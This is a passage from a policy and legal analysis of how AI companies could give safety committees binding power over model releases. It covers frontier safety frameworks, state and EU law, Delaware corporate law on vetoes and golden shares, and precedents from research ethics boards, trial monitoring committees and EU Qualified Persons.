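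Employees can object more easily than outsiders. At least 200 of them must receive the final Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, the policy promised this to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed it to protect the most sensitive information as the company grew. Staff can report breaches anonymously to their choice of at least two recipients, one of whom must be a director if the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns in public. The board receives an update on staff reports every quarter. These reports could give a board committee useful information that does not pass through the chief executive.

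### Four other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The table is based on the versions they published in 2025.

| Body | Who appoints it | Its power | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google DeepMind:** internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Company management | Must find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level | Not stated; the councils are part of management |
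| **Meta:** a leadership team | Company management | Can ask for more tests, require safeguards or approve the release | Not stated; the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most shareholder votes |
| **Microsoft:** the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Company management | Make the final decision on deployment | The framework names nobody, but the chief executive and the board outrank them |
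| **xAI:** "risk owners" for particular dangers, such as weapons or loss of control | Company management | Responsible for reducing the risk assigned to them | Not stated; the framework does not name a final decision-maker for releases |

Google DeepMind's rule is formally the strongest of the four because a release needs a positive finding, so a model is held back by default if the council is undecided or hasn't finished its work. But the council's members work for the company whose product they are judging. Microsoft's framework makes clear which officers are to blame for a bad decision. xAI assigns each danger an owner, which may improve the work on that danger, but a model can pose several moderate risks at once, and someone has to weigh them together.

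All four frameworks leave the decision to management, and none gives a body of independent directors the power to refuse a release.

### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed in September goes further than these frameworks in one respect, because it calls for independent directors. A committee of these directors is the last of the accord's four layers of checks. It receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they describe.

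A company can easily ignore an audit finding and launch anyway, but this is harder when a committee tracks each finding until someone resolves it. If management refuses to act, the committee can take the matter to the full board, which does have the power to stop a release.

But the accord gives the committee no such power of its own. The signatories agreed to police themselves, and there is no penalty for a company that ignores its committee or never sets one up. A broken promise could still have legal consequences if it misled the public, as California alleges in its suit against OpenAI, but the penalty would be for the misleading statement, not the release.

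Since then, the signatories' actions have mostly concerned testing. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside evaluators in November. Anthropic has a board committee that may fit the fourth layer, if its two members count as independent and it receives the audit reports. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model and wait 14 days before using newly trained AI for research on future models. In the essay announcing these steps, Amodei asked for rules stricter than the accord, including risk assessments for models that companies use only internally and mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. None of these measures gives a committee the final decision on whether to release a model.

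### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety plan enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a very large model must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure this happens.

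SB 53 lets each company decide whether to have a safety committee, name a responsible person or give anyone a veto. If a company's framework did give a committee a veto, ignoring the committee would break the law as well as the company's policy. The company could still amend the framework to remove the veto.

A company can avoid that effect by keeping its more ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic's policy states that the company handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has divided its rules similarly, which Not For Private Gain complained about. The state still has some power over the other documents, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But proving that a statement was misleading is harder than proving that a company skipped a step in its own framework.

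SB 53 does more for staff. It bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a person with authority over them in the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The protection against retaliation does not cover every employee, nor does it cover reports to journalists or researchers at other laboratories.

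The statute's penalties apply to the company, not to committee members, and can reach $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (the figure Mowshowitz cites), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have given a cautious committee a strong legal argument against a dangerous launch, but legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments that dropped it and brought the act close to California's model. Companies must publish and follow a safety framework and report a safety incident within 72 hours. They again choose their own governance structure, and the act doesn't require a committee or a veto. It has no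 whistleblower section, so staff rely on the state's general labour law. The company pays any fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union has the most detailed governance rules. The safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the risk, owning it, monitoring it, and checking that the other three work. It suggests a board committee as one way to handle oversight. The executive who monitors the risk, such as a chief risk officer, must not also run the research or product work that creates it. This rule directly addresses the problem of mixed motives, and neither California nor New York has anything like it.

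The chapter also requires a developer to set out in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must hold it back, restrict it or reduce the risk before going ahead. The developer makes this judgment itself, and the code gives no committee a veto over it, but the developer must be able to defend its answer to the EU's AI Office. The EU's whistleblower directive protects staff who report breaches, as does the code's own commitment against retaliation.

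The code is voluntary, but following it gives companies an easier way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The act's fines for these developers also fall on the companies themselves, and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with Anthropic's revenue, they could reach billions of dollars, which makes EU law a more serious concern for its board than California law.

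### The objection from competition

If a safety committee stops one company's model, a less careful rival may release a similar one the next month. The first company then loses customers and influence, and the public is no safer. Anthropic gave this reason for weakening its pledge to pause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy contained a commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the current text, the company explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that stops alone lets "the developers with the weakest protections" set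 the pace and loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The new commitments depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It also promises a delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single rival introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but doesn't promise to delay the model.

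These promises leave out the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where no commitment applies. That may be sincere, but it does not oblige the company to pause. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it has a strong financial reason to conclude that rivals are close behind. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to competitors if it does not use AI to speed up its own research.

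The objection is a good one against an unconditional promise to stop. It is weaker against a veto, which only determines who decides. A committee could still approve a model if, given what rivals were doing, blocking it would do more harm than good. Even OpenAI's directors, who are not allowed to consider shareholders' money in a safety decision, could consider whether a careless competitor's lead would harm humanity. But with a veto, people who are not responsible for delivering a launch would weigh the argument about competitors. They might find it less convincing than management does, and would sometimes be right to.

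Anthropic's conduct also suggests that a company can slow down alone and survive. In November it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei attributed this to a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he called the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose 15.9% that day.

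One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. The delay was also short, and management chose it and can end it. A six-month delay imposed by a committee against management's wishes would be a much harder test. Delays may also give up more progress than they used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

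The usual reply to the objection is that the law should require the same safeguards of every developer. A committee could then refuse an unsafe model without losing customers to a competitor, because the competitor would have to meet the same standard. Anthropic accepts this reasoning. Its policy describes outside governance of all the leading developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations, and Amodei's November essay proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

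Even if every company's safety committee had a veto, the company with the stricter committee would still lose ground, because two committees can reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. The rules would also have to set a common standard for what counts as safe enough. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets one, and the EU's code largely leaves it to each developer.

American rules also would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. That lead leaves time for a committee to hold a model for several weeks while engineers fix a problem, but a year-long refusal could use all of it.

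## Can company law make a veto that the chief executive and board cannot undo?

Delaware law lets a company create a veto that its chief executive and board cannot undo, if the company writes the veto into its charter or attaches it to a special share. Other forms of veto are easier to set up but also easier to undo. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board runs the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, so a veto that binds the board needs a basis in one of them.

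### Policies and board committees

A company policy lasts only as long as the people who adopted it want to keep it. A chief executive can withdraw their own policy with a memo. The board can repeal one of its policies by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, unless the charter or bylaws require more votes.

A safety officer whose employment contract promises them the final decision on releases is not much better protected. Section 122(5) makes any delegation of authority to an officer subject to section 141(a), and the board normally decides how long officers serve. A dismissed officer might win damages, but by then the company would already have released the model.

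A board committee has a stronger veto, at least against the chief executive. While the board's grant of power under section 141(c) stands, a refusal by the committee has the same force as a refusal by the board. But the board can take the power back by passing a new resolution. Putting the committee in the bylaws helps only a little, because most charters let directors amend the bylaws too. Every voting member of the committee must be a director, so outside scientists and safety staff can only advise it unless they join the board.

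### When a contract can tie the board's hands

A company might create a veto through a contract with an outside body, because it cannot rewrite the contract without that body's agreement. However, a board that signs away too much of its authority may violate section 141(a). Delaware's courts dealt with this problem in a long dispute about an investment bank, Moelis & Company.

In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with Ken Moelis, its founder, chief executive and chairman. The board needed his prior consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting a budget, and appointing or removing senior officers. A shareholder sued in March 2023. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the trial judge, Laster (2024), held that the 18 consent rights, taken together, were invalid.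 He applied a 1956 test of whether an arrangement removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. The company argued that its founder only had vetoes, but Laster answered that this made no difference, because a board that needs someone else's approval for nearly everything no longer runs the company.

He accepted that some contracts can limit a board. A lender can restrict dividends and a supplier can insist on exclusivity, because those are ordinary commercial terms. The Moelis agreement was not part of a commercial deal, had no end date, and gave the board no way to terminate it. In a similar case in 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that a right to approve large transactions was invalid in an agreement about how to govern the company, but could well be valid in a commercial agreement.

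If an insurer requires independent testing before it covers a new AI model, a court would probably treat that condition as commercial. A stand-alone agreement that gives a safety institute a permanent veto over releases looks more like the Moelis agreement. It would cover one kind of decision instead of 18, and Laster left open whether a shorter list would have been valid. But deciding what to release is a large part of running a company that sells access to AI models.

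Delaware's legislature responded within months with section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. The section lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective shareholders despite section 141(a). The company can promise not to do something, or to do it only with the consent of particular people or bodies. Such a promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid the same term in a charter.

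Under section 122(18) of Delaware's company law, the other party to the contract must be a current or prospective shareholder, but the text does not say that the body giving consent must own shares. A company could therefore promise a shareholder that it will not release a model without a safety committee's approval. OpenAI's contract with its nonprofit, a large shareholder, seems to fit this pattern. A safety institute that owns no shares cannot make such a contract itself, though the company might fix that by selling it a few.

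On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. The shareholder had waited nearly nine years after the agreement was signed. The court did not decide whether the consent rights were valid, as the law firm Debevoise pointed out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). It held only that they were "voidable", not "void". According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, a company can ratify a voidable act later and can defend it by arguing that the challenger waited too long. It can do neither for a void act. The Moelis agreement was voidable because the company could lawfully have achieved the same result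 another way, for example through its charter.

A safety contract that falls outside section 122(18) takes effect and stays in effect until someone successfully challenges it. A shareholder who sues promptly might still win, and the first refusal of a profitable release would give shareholders a good reason to sue.

A valid contract that grants consent rights may also let the board override them. The founders of Goosehead Insurance held consent rights similar to Ken Moelis's. To settle a lawsuit, they accepted a clause that lets the board act without their consent if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require this. The board normally has to give the founders notice and a hearing first, and they can challenge its decision in court. Laster (2026) observed in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* that the board still has less freedom than it would without the agreement. But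 a safety committee with such a clause in its contract would not have a true veto.

The two sides can also agree to cancel a contract, which is a particular weakness where most of one side's directors also sit on the other's board, as at OpenAI.

### The charter and the special share

A veto is safer in the charter, because section 141(a) expressly allows a charter to change who exercises the board's powers. Laster wrote that Ken Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter. He cited a 1966 decision in which Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a charter provision that let a company's general counsel break board deadlocks.

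Under Section 141(d), a charter can also give some directors more votes than others on a particular matter. A company could give its safety directors one vote each on most business but enough votes on releases to outvote the other directors combined.

Neither the chief executive nor the board alone can remove a veto written into the company's charter. Amending a charter ordinarily requires a board resolution and a shareholder vote, and the charter can set a higher threshold for that vote, such as 80%. Without a higher threshold, the shareholder vote may offer little protection at a company where the founders hold most of the general votes, as they do at Anthropic.

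Even a charter cannot give directors permanent tenure or take away shareholders' statutory right to remove them. Lawyers also used to worry that boards had core powers that no charter could limit. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void Corporate* (2026), Laster concluded in his *Goosehead* opinion that the Supreme Court had "implicitly rejected" that idea in *Moelis*. This is only a trial judge's reading of what a higher court implied, but it makes a charter veto look safer than it did in 2024.

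Laster thought the Supreme Court had also rejected a milder version of the idea, in which a charter could give away core powers only if the recipient took on the directors' fiduciary duties. If he is right, an outside safety body could control releases without owing those duties. Experts might be more willing to serve on it, but they would be harder to hold responsible for a careless approval. A company could avoid the uncertainty by stating in its charter which duties come with the veto.

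The strongest form of veto is a special share, often called a golden share, whose holder must consent to each release. The share need not carry a right to profits. Many charters let the board issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, and those terms then become part of the charter. A board with that authority could create the share without another shareholder vote.

Veto rights are common in business. Venture capital funds often take preferred shares that let them block major company decisions (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). With an AI safety veto, the holder would be a trust or a safety institute, protecting the public instead of an investment.

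A company normally needs the holder's consent to weaken a golden share's rights, but it might get around this with a merger. In 1940, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a company to use a merger to convert its preferred shares into new ones and wipe out the unpaid dividends attached to them. A company could try the same thing with a golden share by merging with an empty company it set up for the purpose. To prevent this, the share's terms should give its holder a separate vote on mergers, which Laster regarded as workable if drafted properly.

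The objection to a veto this strong is that nobody can easily correct its holder's mistakes. By the time of Laster's ruling, Ken Moelis held about 6.5% of his company's equity but could still block almost anything the board proposed. A safety institute might own only its one share. Shareholders can replace directors they think are too cautious, but they could not replace the institute. A company could reduce this risk by limiting the veto to severe dangers and having it expire after, say, ten years unless shareholders renew it, though an expiry date would also give management a reason to wait until the veto lapsed.

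### Who could enforce it

The board can enforce a veto against the chief executive without going to court, by ordering him to stop the release or dismissing him. If the board itself wants the release, someone else has to enforce the veto.

A shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to enforce the charter. Section 124 also lets shareholders seek an order against an act that exceeds the company's powers, which might include a release that the charter forbids. But under that section, an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. Customers who had already signed contracts to use the model would keep them unless the court thought it fair to set them aside, in which case it could award those customers compensation. A lawsuit is therefore much more useful before a launch than after it, and almost useless once the company has published the model's weights.

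Ordinary shareholders may not want to sue, since the launch could make their shares more valuable. The holder of a special share has a clearer role and a simpler case, because it only needs to show that the company needed its consent and did not get it. A shareholder with a contract under section 122(18) can use any remedy available under the law that governs the contract, which can include damages and a court order requiring the company to keep its promise.

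Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to stop any Delaware company from carrying on unauthorised business, or to dissolve it. If a charity holds the veto, the attorney general has a more practical option, which is to sue directors who neglect the charity's mission. This applies to OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, so someone else would need to enforce its veto.

Public benefit status lets directors turn down a profitable release, but it does not give anyone a veto. If directors fail to balance profit against the company's stated purpose, only shareholders can sue. According to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

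At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the 2% stake needed to sue would be $10 billion of stock. At a listed company the threshold is never more than $2 million, which a pension fund can easily meet but most small investors cannot. The threshold discourages nuisance suits. It also prevents members of the public, whom the company is supposed to benefit, from suing over this duty unless they own enough shares.

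Public benefit companies must also report to their shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served their purpose. The Delaware Code lets a charter require the company to report more often, make its reports public and obtain certification from a third party. A charter could therefore require the company to disclose every year how often its safety committee had refused a release and whether anyone had tried to get around a refusal.

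### A committee required by law

All of these arrangements depend on a company agreeing to limit itself. The law professors Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. Its three members would be independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and the private sector. The committee would monitor risks with help from inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the board, require regular audits and hold management to the framework.

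They argue that the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not resolved the conflict between mission and profit, and cite the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, after the board crisis. They also doubted that other areas of law would make up for this, because President Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety, Congress had no safety bill close to passing, and most lawsuits against AI developers were about copyright. California and New York have since passed safety laws, but neither state requires a committee.

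Fan and Nguyen model their safety committee on the committees that public companies use to oversee audits, executive pay and board nominations. The comparison is helpful but a little loose. The federal regulation they cite mostly makes companies disclose whether they have these committees, and stock exchange rules do more to require them. An audit committee also has some stronger powers than they would give a safety committee. By their own description, it approves the auditors' work in advance and runs the channel for complaints about accounting. A safety committee with similar powers could approve the choice of outside testers and hear from staff directly.

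Fan and Nguyen admit that startups need most of their money to build models, but consider the cost of their proposal acceptable given the danger. Three more directors would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing but a serious one for a ten-person firm that builds an app on someone else's model, so the law would need a size threshold like California's.

Limiting the requirement to startups would leave out Google, Microsoft and Meta. A company could also avoid one state's requirement by reincorporating in another state, unless enough states adopted the same rule. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association publish the list of possible committee members, which is awkward because its members invest in the companies the committees would slow down.

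More importantly, under the proposal the committee would make recommendations and the board would decide, so the committee would have no veto. A legislature could go further, since section 141(a) allows exceptions in the statute as well as in the charter.

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law could serve as a model. When a company makes certain deals with its controlling shareholder, the law can protect the people involved from lawsuits if an independent committee approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. The board must have given that committee the power to reject the deal. A similar rule for AI could protect directors who let a safety committee make the final decision on a release. Adopting this arrangement would be voluntary, but the legal protection would give companies a reason to do it. However, a weak committee might approve every release, and everyone involved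 would still be protected.

### A refusal and the ways around it

Suppose a board resolution gives an AI company's safety committee of three directors the power to refuse releases. The committee finds that a new model is too good at breaking into hospital networks and refuses to release it. Management has promised the model to customers by the end of the month, and most of the board agrees with management.

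The simplest way around the veto is to change who votes. The board can replace committee members or add two friendlier ones. Section 141(c)(2) also lets it choose alternates who step in when a member is absent or disqualified. Management could then schedule a vote for a day when the strictest member is travelling, or claim that she has a conflict of interest.

A charter can protect the veto by giving it to directors elected by holders of a special class of shares. Under section 141(k), only those holders can remove these directors without cause. Shareholders in general can still remove them for cause, such as serious misconduct, but a disagreement about a model would hardly qualify. The charter should attach the veto to these directors' seats, not to a committee that the board appoints, because Laster held in *Moelis* that the board decides who sits on its committees. The Supreme Court did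 not address that part of his ruling.

The board might instead leave the members in place and rewrite the resolution. Moving the veto into the charter stops the board from changing it alone, and adding a special share with its own vote on charter amendments and mergers also stops the board and the other shareholders from changing it together.

A company could also avoid the veto by letting a subsidiary or partner release the model. Several clauses of Ken Moelis's agreement covered the bank's subsidiaries and the affiliates it controlled, and a safety veto needs to cover at least as much. It should also treat giving the model to a partner as a release. That rule would have required approval before Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India.

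Management could also claim that it is not releasing anything. It might offer the model to 200,000 people as a "research preview", use it only inside the company, or present it as an update to a model that the committee has already approved. A loose definition of what needs approval would make such claims easier. After the Goosehead settlement, for example, the founders' consent right over new lines of business no longer covered anything "similar, ancillary, complementary or related to" what the company already did. An AI company could describe almost any new model that way.

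It is better to define a release by who gets access, whatever the company calls it. Any use by people outside the company, except a limited number of named safety testers, would need the committee's approval. Internal deployment would also need approval once the model could act on live computer systems without a person checking each step. The committee would decide doubtful cases before anyone got access. This would give it more work and could delay urgent repairs, so the charter might let staff make minor fixes under rules the committee had approved in advance.

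Management could also run the tests again, show the committee only the reassuring results and ask it to reconsider. To guard against this, the charter could entitle the committee to all the raw results, including those from failed or unfinished tests, and let it question staff and hire its own testers at the company's expense. A senior officer would sign a statement that nothing important was missing, and any approval the committee had given would lapse if the statement turned out to be false. Delaware law also gives directors a right to inspect company records for purposes related to their role, whereas an outside body has only the access the company has granted it.

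These rules still would not help if management never ran a test. The charter should therefore require the committee to choose the tests before testing begins, and the model should not be released until the committee has the results and approves the release.

Finally, management might ignore the refusal and launch. A company can release software in minutes, while even an urgent court hearing takes longer to arrange. The veto holder should therefore have a right to advance notice of every release, perhaps ten days, and the company should agree beforehand that a court may order it to stop. If management also skips the notice, a court could still order the company to shut off access, provided the model runs only on computers the company controls.

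## What have binding safety vetoes done in other fields?

No AI company is known to have the kind of veto that a Delaware charter could create, so evidence about how such vetoes work has to come from other fields. American research ethics boards and the Qualified Persons who certify medicines in the European Union have binding vetoes. NASA's safety engineers have a weaker power, which is to take an objection up to the head of the agency, who then decides.

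### Research ethics boards

Congress made ethics boards a condition of federal research grants in 1974. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for almost thirty years. American regulations call the boards institutional review boards, or IRBs.

Review boards get their veto from section 46.112 of the federal research rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*. Officials at a university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The same rule at an AI company would leave the chief executive free to cancel a model that the safety committee had approved.

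Section 46.112 applies to research that the federal government funds or conducts. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats it in the same words for trials that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, so it also covers company-funded trials of new drugs and medical devices. Some privately funded research, such as a study of a new surgical technique, falls outside both rules.

An institutional review board (IRB) needs at least five members with varying backgrounds, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020). At least one must be a scientist, one a non-scientist, and one someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not help review a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

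Research review boards rarely reject proposals outright. The AAUP, an association of American professors, cited a study for the National Institutes of Health that found boards rejected few proposals but approved fewer than 20% as submitted. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that one Italian committee rejected only 20 of 822 trial protocols between 2014 and 2018 but asked for changes to about 45%.

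The power to refuse seems to work mostly by making researchers accept changes, so a committee that rarely refuses may still have a lot of influence. A committee that never asks for changes is more worrying. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1969 survey in which 34% of boards had never modified or rejected a project. Judging from Kolter's brief testimony, OpenAI's SSC seems closer to the modern pattern.

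Ethics review can delay research by weeks or years. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that 75% of the university's full-board reviews were complete within 41 days in the third quarter of 2026. IFP, a think tank that wants researchers to be able to choose their review board, found much longer waits. One study of a rare disease waited two and a half years for approval, although it used only tissue samples already in storage. IFP was looking for bad examples, so this is not a typical wait.

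IFP also cites an estimate that delays to a heart-attack trial published in 1988 caused several thousand deaths. Estimates like this are rough, but delaying a good treatment can kill people too, and nobody can identify them afterwards.

Some of the delay occurs before the boards receive an application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a single quality-improvement study through 14 boards. Approval took 14 days on average, but the researchers at each site took 45 days to submit their application, perhaps because they found the regulations hard to interpret.

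The boards in that study also treated the same project differently. Twelve gave it a fast-track review and two discussed it at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to document participants' consent. IFP describes a review of 52 earlier studies that found similar variation, even between boards reviewing identical protocols. Some variation is inevitable when the rules require people to judge whether a risk is reasonable, but it means a researcher's chances of approval depend partly on which board gets the application.

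### The fictitious device

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes an undercover test of the system by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent their plan for human tests to three independent boards, private bodies that review other organisations' research.

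Two of the boards raised serious objections. One asked for the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned but nobody had run. A member of the other called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board thought the device was "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. The investigators had falsely told that board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked the FDA's public database.

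The investigators had picked boards that required little paperwork, so the result does not mean that a third of all boards would fail. But all three had the same legal power to refuse, and the one that approved the plan failed because it didn't check what the applicant told it. An AI safety committee that relies on management's summary of the test results could make the same mistake.

The test also showed that a company that can choose among several review boards needs only one careless board to get approval. Kutz's team set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery.

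The board that approved the fictitious device later closed, but the government still knows little about how well the others work. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, overseen by two federal offices. One aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the FDA, averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. Neither had assessed how well the boards protect people. By December 2025, three of GAO's four recommendations were still open. GAO closed the fourth, on measuring effectiveness, because officials had consulted experts, although they had adopted no new measure.

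Research has not filled the gap. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covered 198 papers on ethics review, but only seven studied the people who took part in experiments. Klitzman's *When IRBs Say No* reported that only seven of 30 commercial boards agreed to take part in a study of how they work, and that the four largest declined. *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics* (Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues, 2019) found that board members are very satisfied with how they protect participants, but this is weak evidence because members rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

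After half a century of binding vetoes, there is good evidence that boards change studies but very little about how many injuries they prevent. An AI company that wants to know whether its committee works should decide how to measure that before the committee starts.

### Suits against board members

Injured participants usually sue the researchers and the institution, which have more money and were more directly involved than the members of the ethics board. The best-known exception is *Robertson v. McGee*. In 2001, people connected with a melanoma vaccine trial in Tulsa, Oklahoma, sued the individual members of the ethics board that had approved it. A federal court dismissed the case in 2002 because the federal research rules gave participants no right to sue. The decision did not rule out a negligence claim in state court.

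Even severe criticism of a board doesn't always lead to a claim against its members. Also in 2001, Maryland's highest court condemned how a Johns Hopkins board handled a study of lead paint in children's homes, but the defendant was the research institute that ran the study.

Advisers can be sued as well. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, his family's suit named a bioethicist who had advised the researchers and had no power to stop them. The family later dropped the claim against him. A company can't protect its committee members from lawsuits just by making the committee advisory, though in practice ethics board members have faced little legal risk, with or without a veto.

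### Clinical trial committees that only recommend

Once a trial has begun, a data monitoring committee often watches the results. This small panel of doctors and statisticians can see which patients received the new drug and how they are doing, while the company and the researchers usually can't. If too many patients on the drug are dying, the committee recommends stopping the trial, but the company normally makes the final decision.

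These recommendations can be very hard to ignore. In December 2006 the committee for a trial of torcetrapib, Pfizer's experimental heart drug, found that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The trial had about 15,000 participants, and Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the drug. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so the same day.

Pfizer had little choice. If it had continued, it would have had to justify that decision to regulators and ethics boards, and the warning would have been very damaging evidence in any later lawsuit. The committee's finding was also simple enough for anyone to understand.

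This is the best example of a safety committee that didn't need a veto. An advisory committee can stop a very expensive project if it sees the data before management does, agrees beforehand on what would justify stopping, and knows that outsiders will find out if the company ignores it. Most AI safety committees lack at least the first of these advantages. Unlike a trial's monitors, who can count deaths, they also have to judge harm that hasn't happened yet.

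### The Qualified Person

The closest precedent for combining a veto with personal liability is in European drug manufacturing. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a Qualified Person to make sure each batch has been made and checked according to the law and the terms of the medicine's licence. The Qualified Person must then certify the batch in a register before the company can sell it. A manufacturer cannot avoid this by leaving the job vacant, because it needs at least one Qualified Person to hold its manufacturing licence.

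Candidates for the job normally need a degree of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject. They also need at least two years' practical experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer, or less if their degree took longer. There is no equivalent qualification for people who approve AI models, so a company could call almost anyone an expert.

The 2001 directive may be replaced. In April 2024 the European Parliament (2024) adopted its position on a new one. EU countries would have to write the new directive into national law before it changed what manufacturers do, so the existing system would not end immediately.

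The Qualified Person's responsibility is personal, but the directive leaves much of the discipline to national governments, which can enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They can also suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, before anyone has proved the allegation. An employer can pay a Qualified Person's fine, but a suspension is hard to make up for because the company can't sign certificates on that person's behalf.

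Professional bodies have written codes for Qualified Persons. The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2018), which applies in Britain, states that every Qualified Person must be subject to a professional code. Elsewhere in Europe, the Qualified Persons' own association wrote a code because it did not know of an official one, according to *New Code of Conduct for QPs developed by EQPA*.

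The main weakness of this veto is that the manufacturer hires and pays the Qualified Person, either as an employee or as a contractor, and the directive does not change this. A company could therefore try to replace someone who refuses too often, or ask a second Qualified Person to sign. But it must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly. This rule does not forbid the dismissal, but an inspector may ask why it happened. AI companies could easily copy the rule by promising to notify a regulator whenever a member leaves the safety committee before their term ends.

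There are few published accounts of regulators disciplining a Qualified Person or of employers pressuring one. That could mean the system works well, or that companies and regulators settle these problems in private. Either way, nobody can use the public record to show that the threat of discipline makes Qualified Persons more careful.

Their power is easier to accept because the manufacturer usually loses only one batch when they refuse. The company can investigate, destroy the batch if necessary and make another. It also has a strong reason to respect the refusal, because it could lose its licence for selling an uncertified batch.

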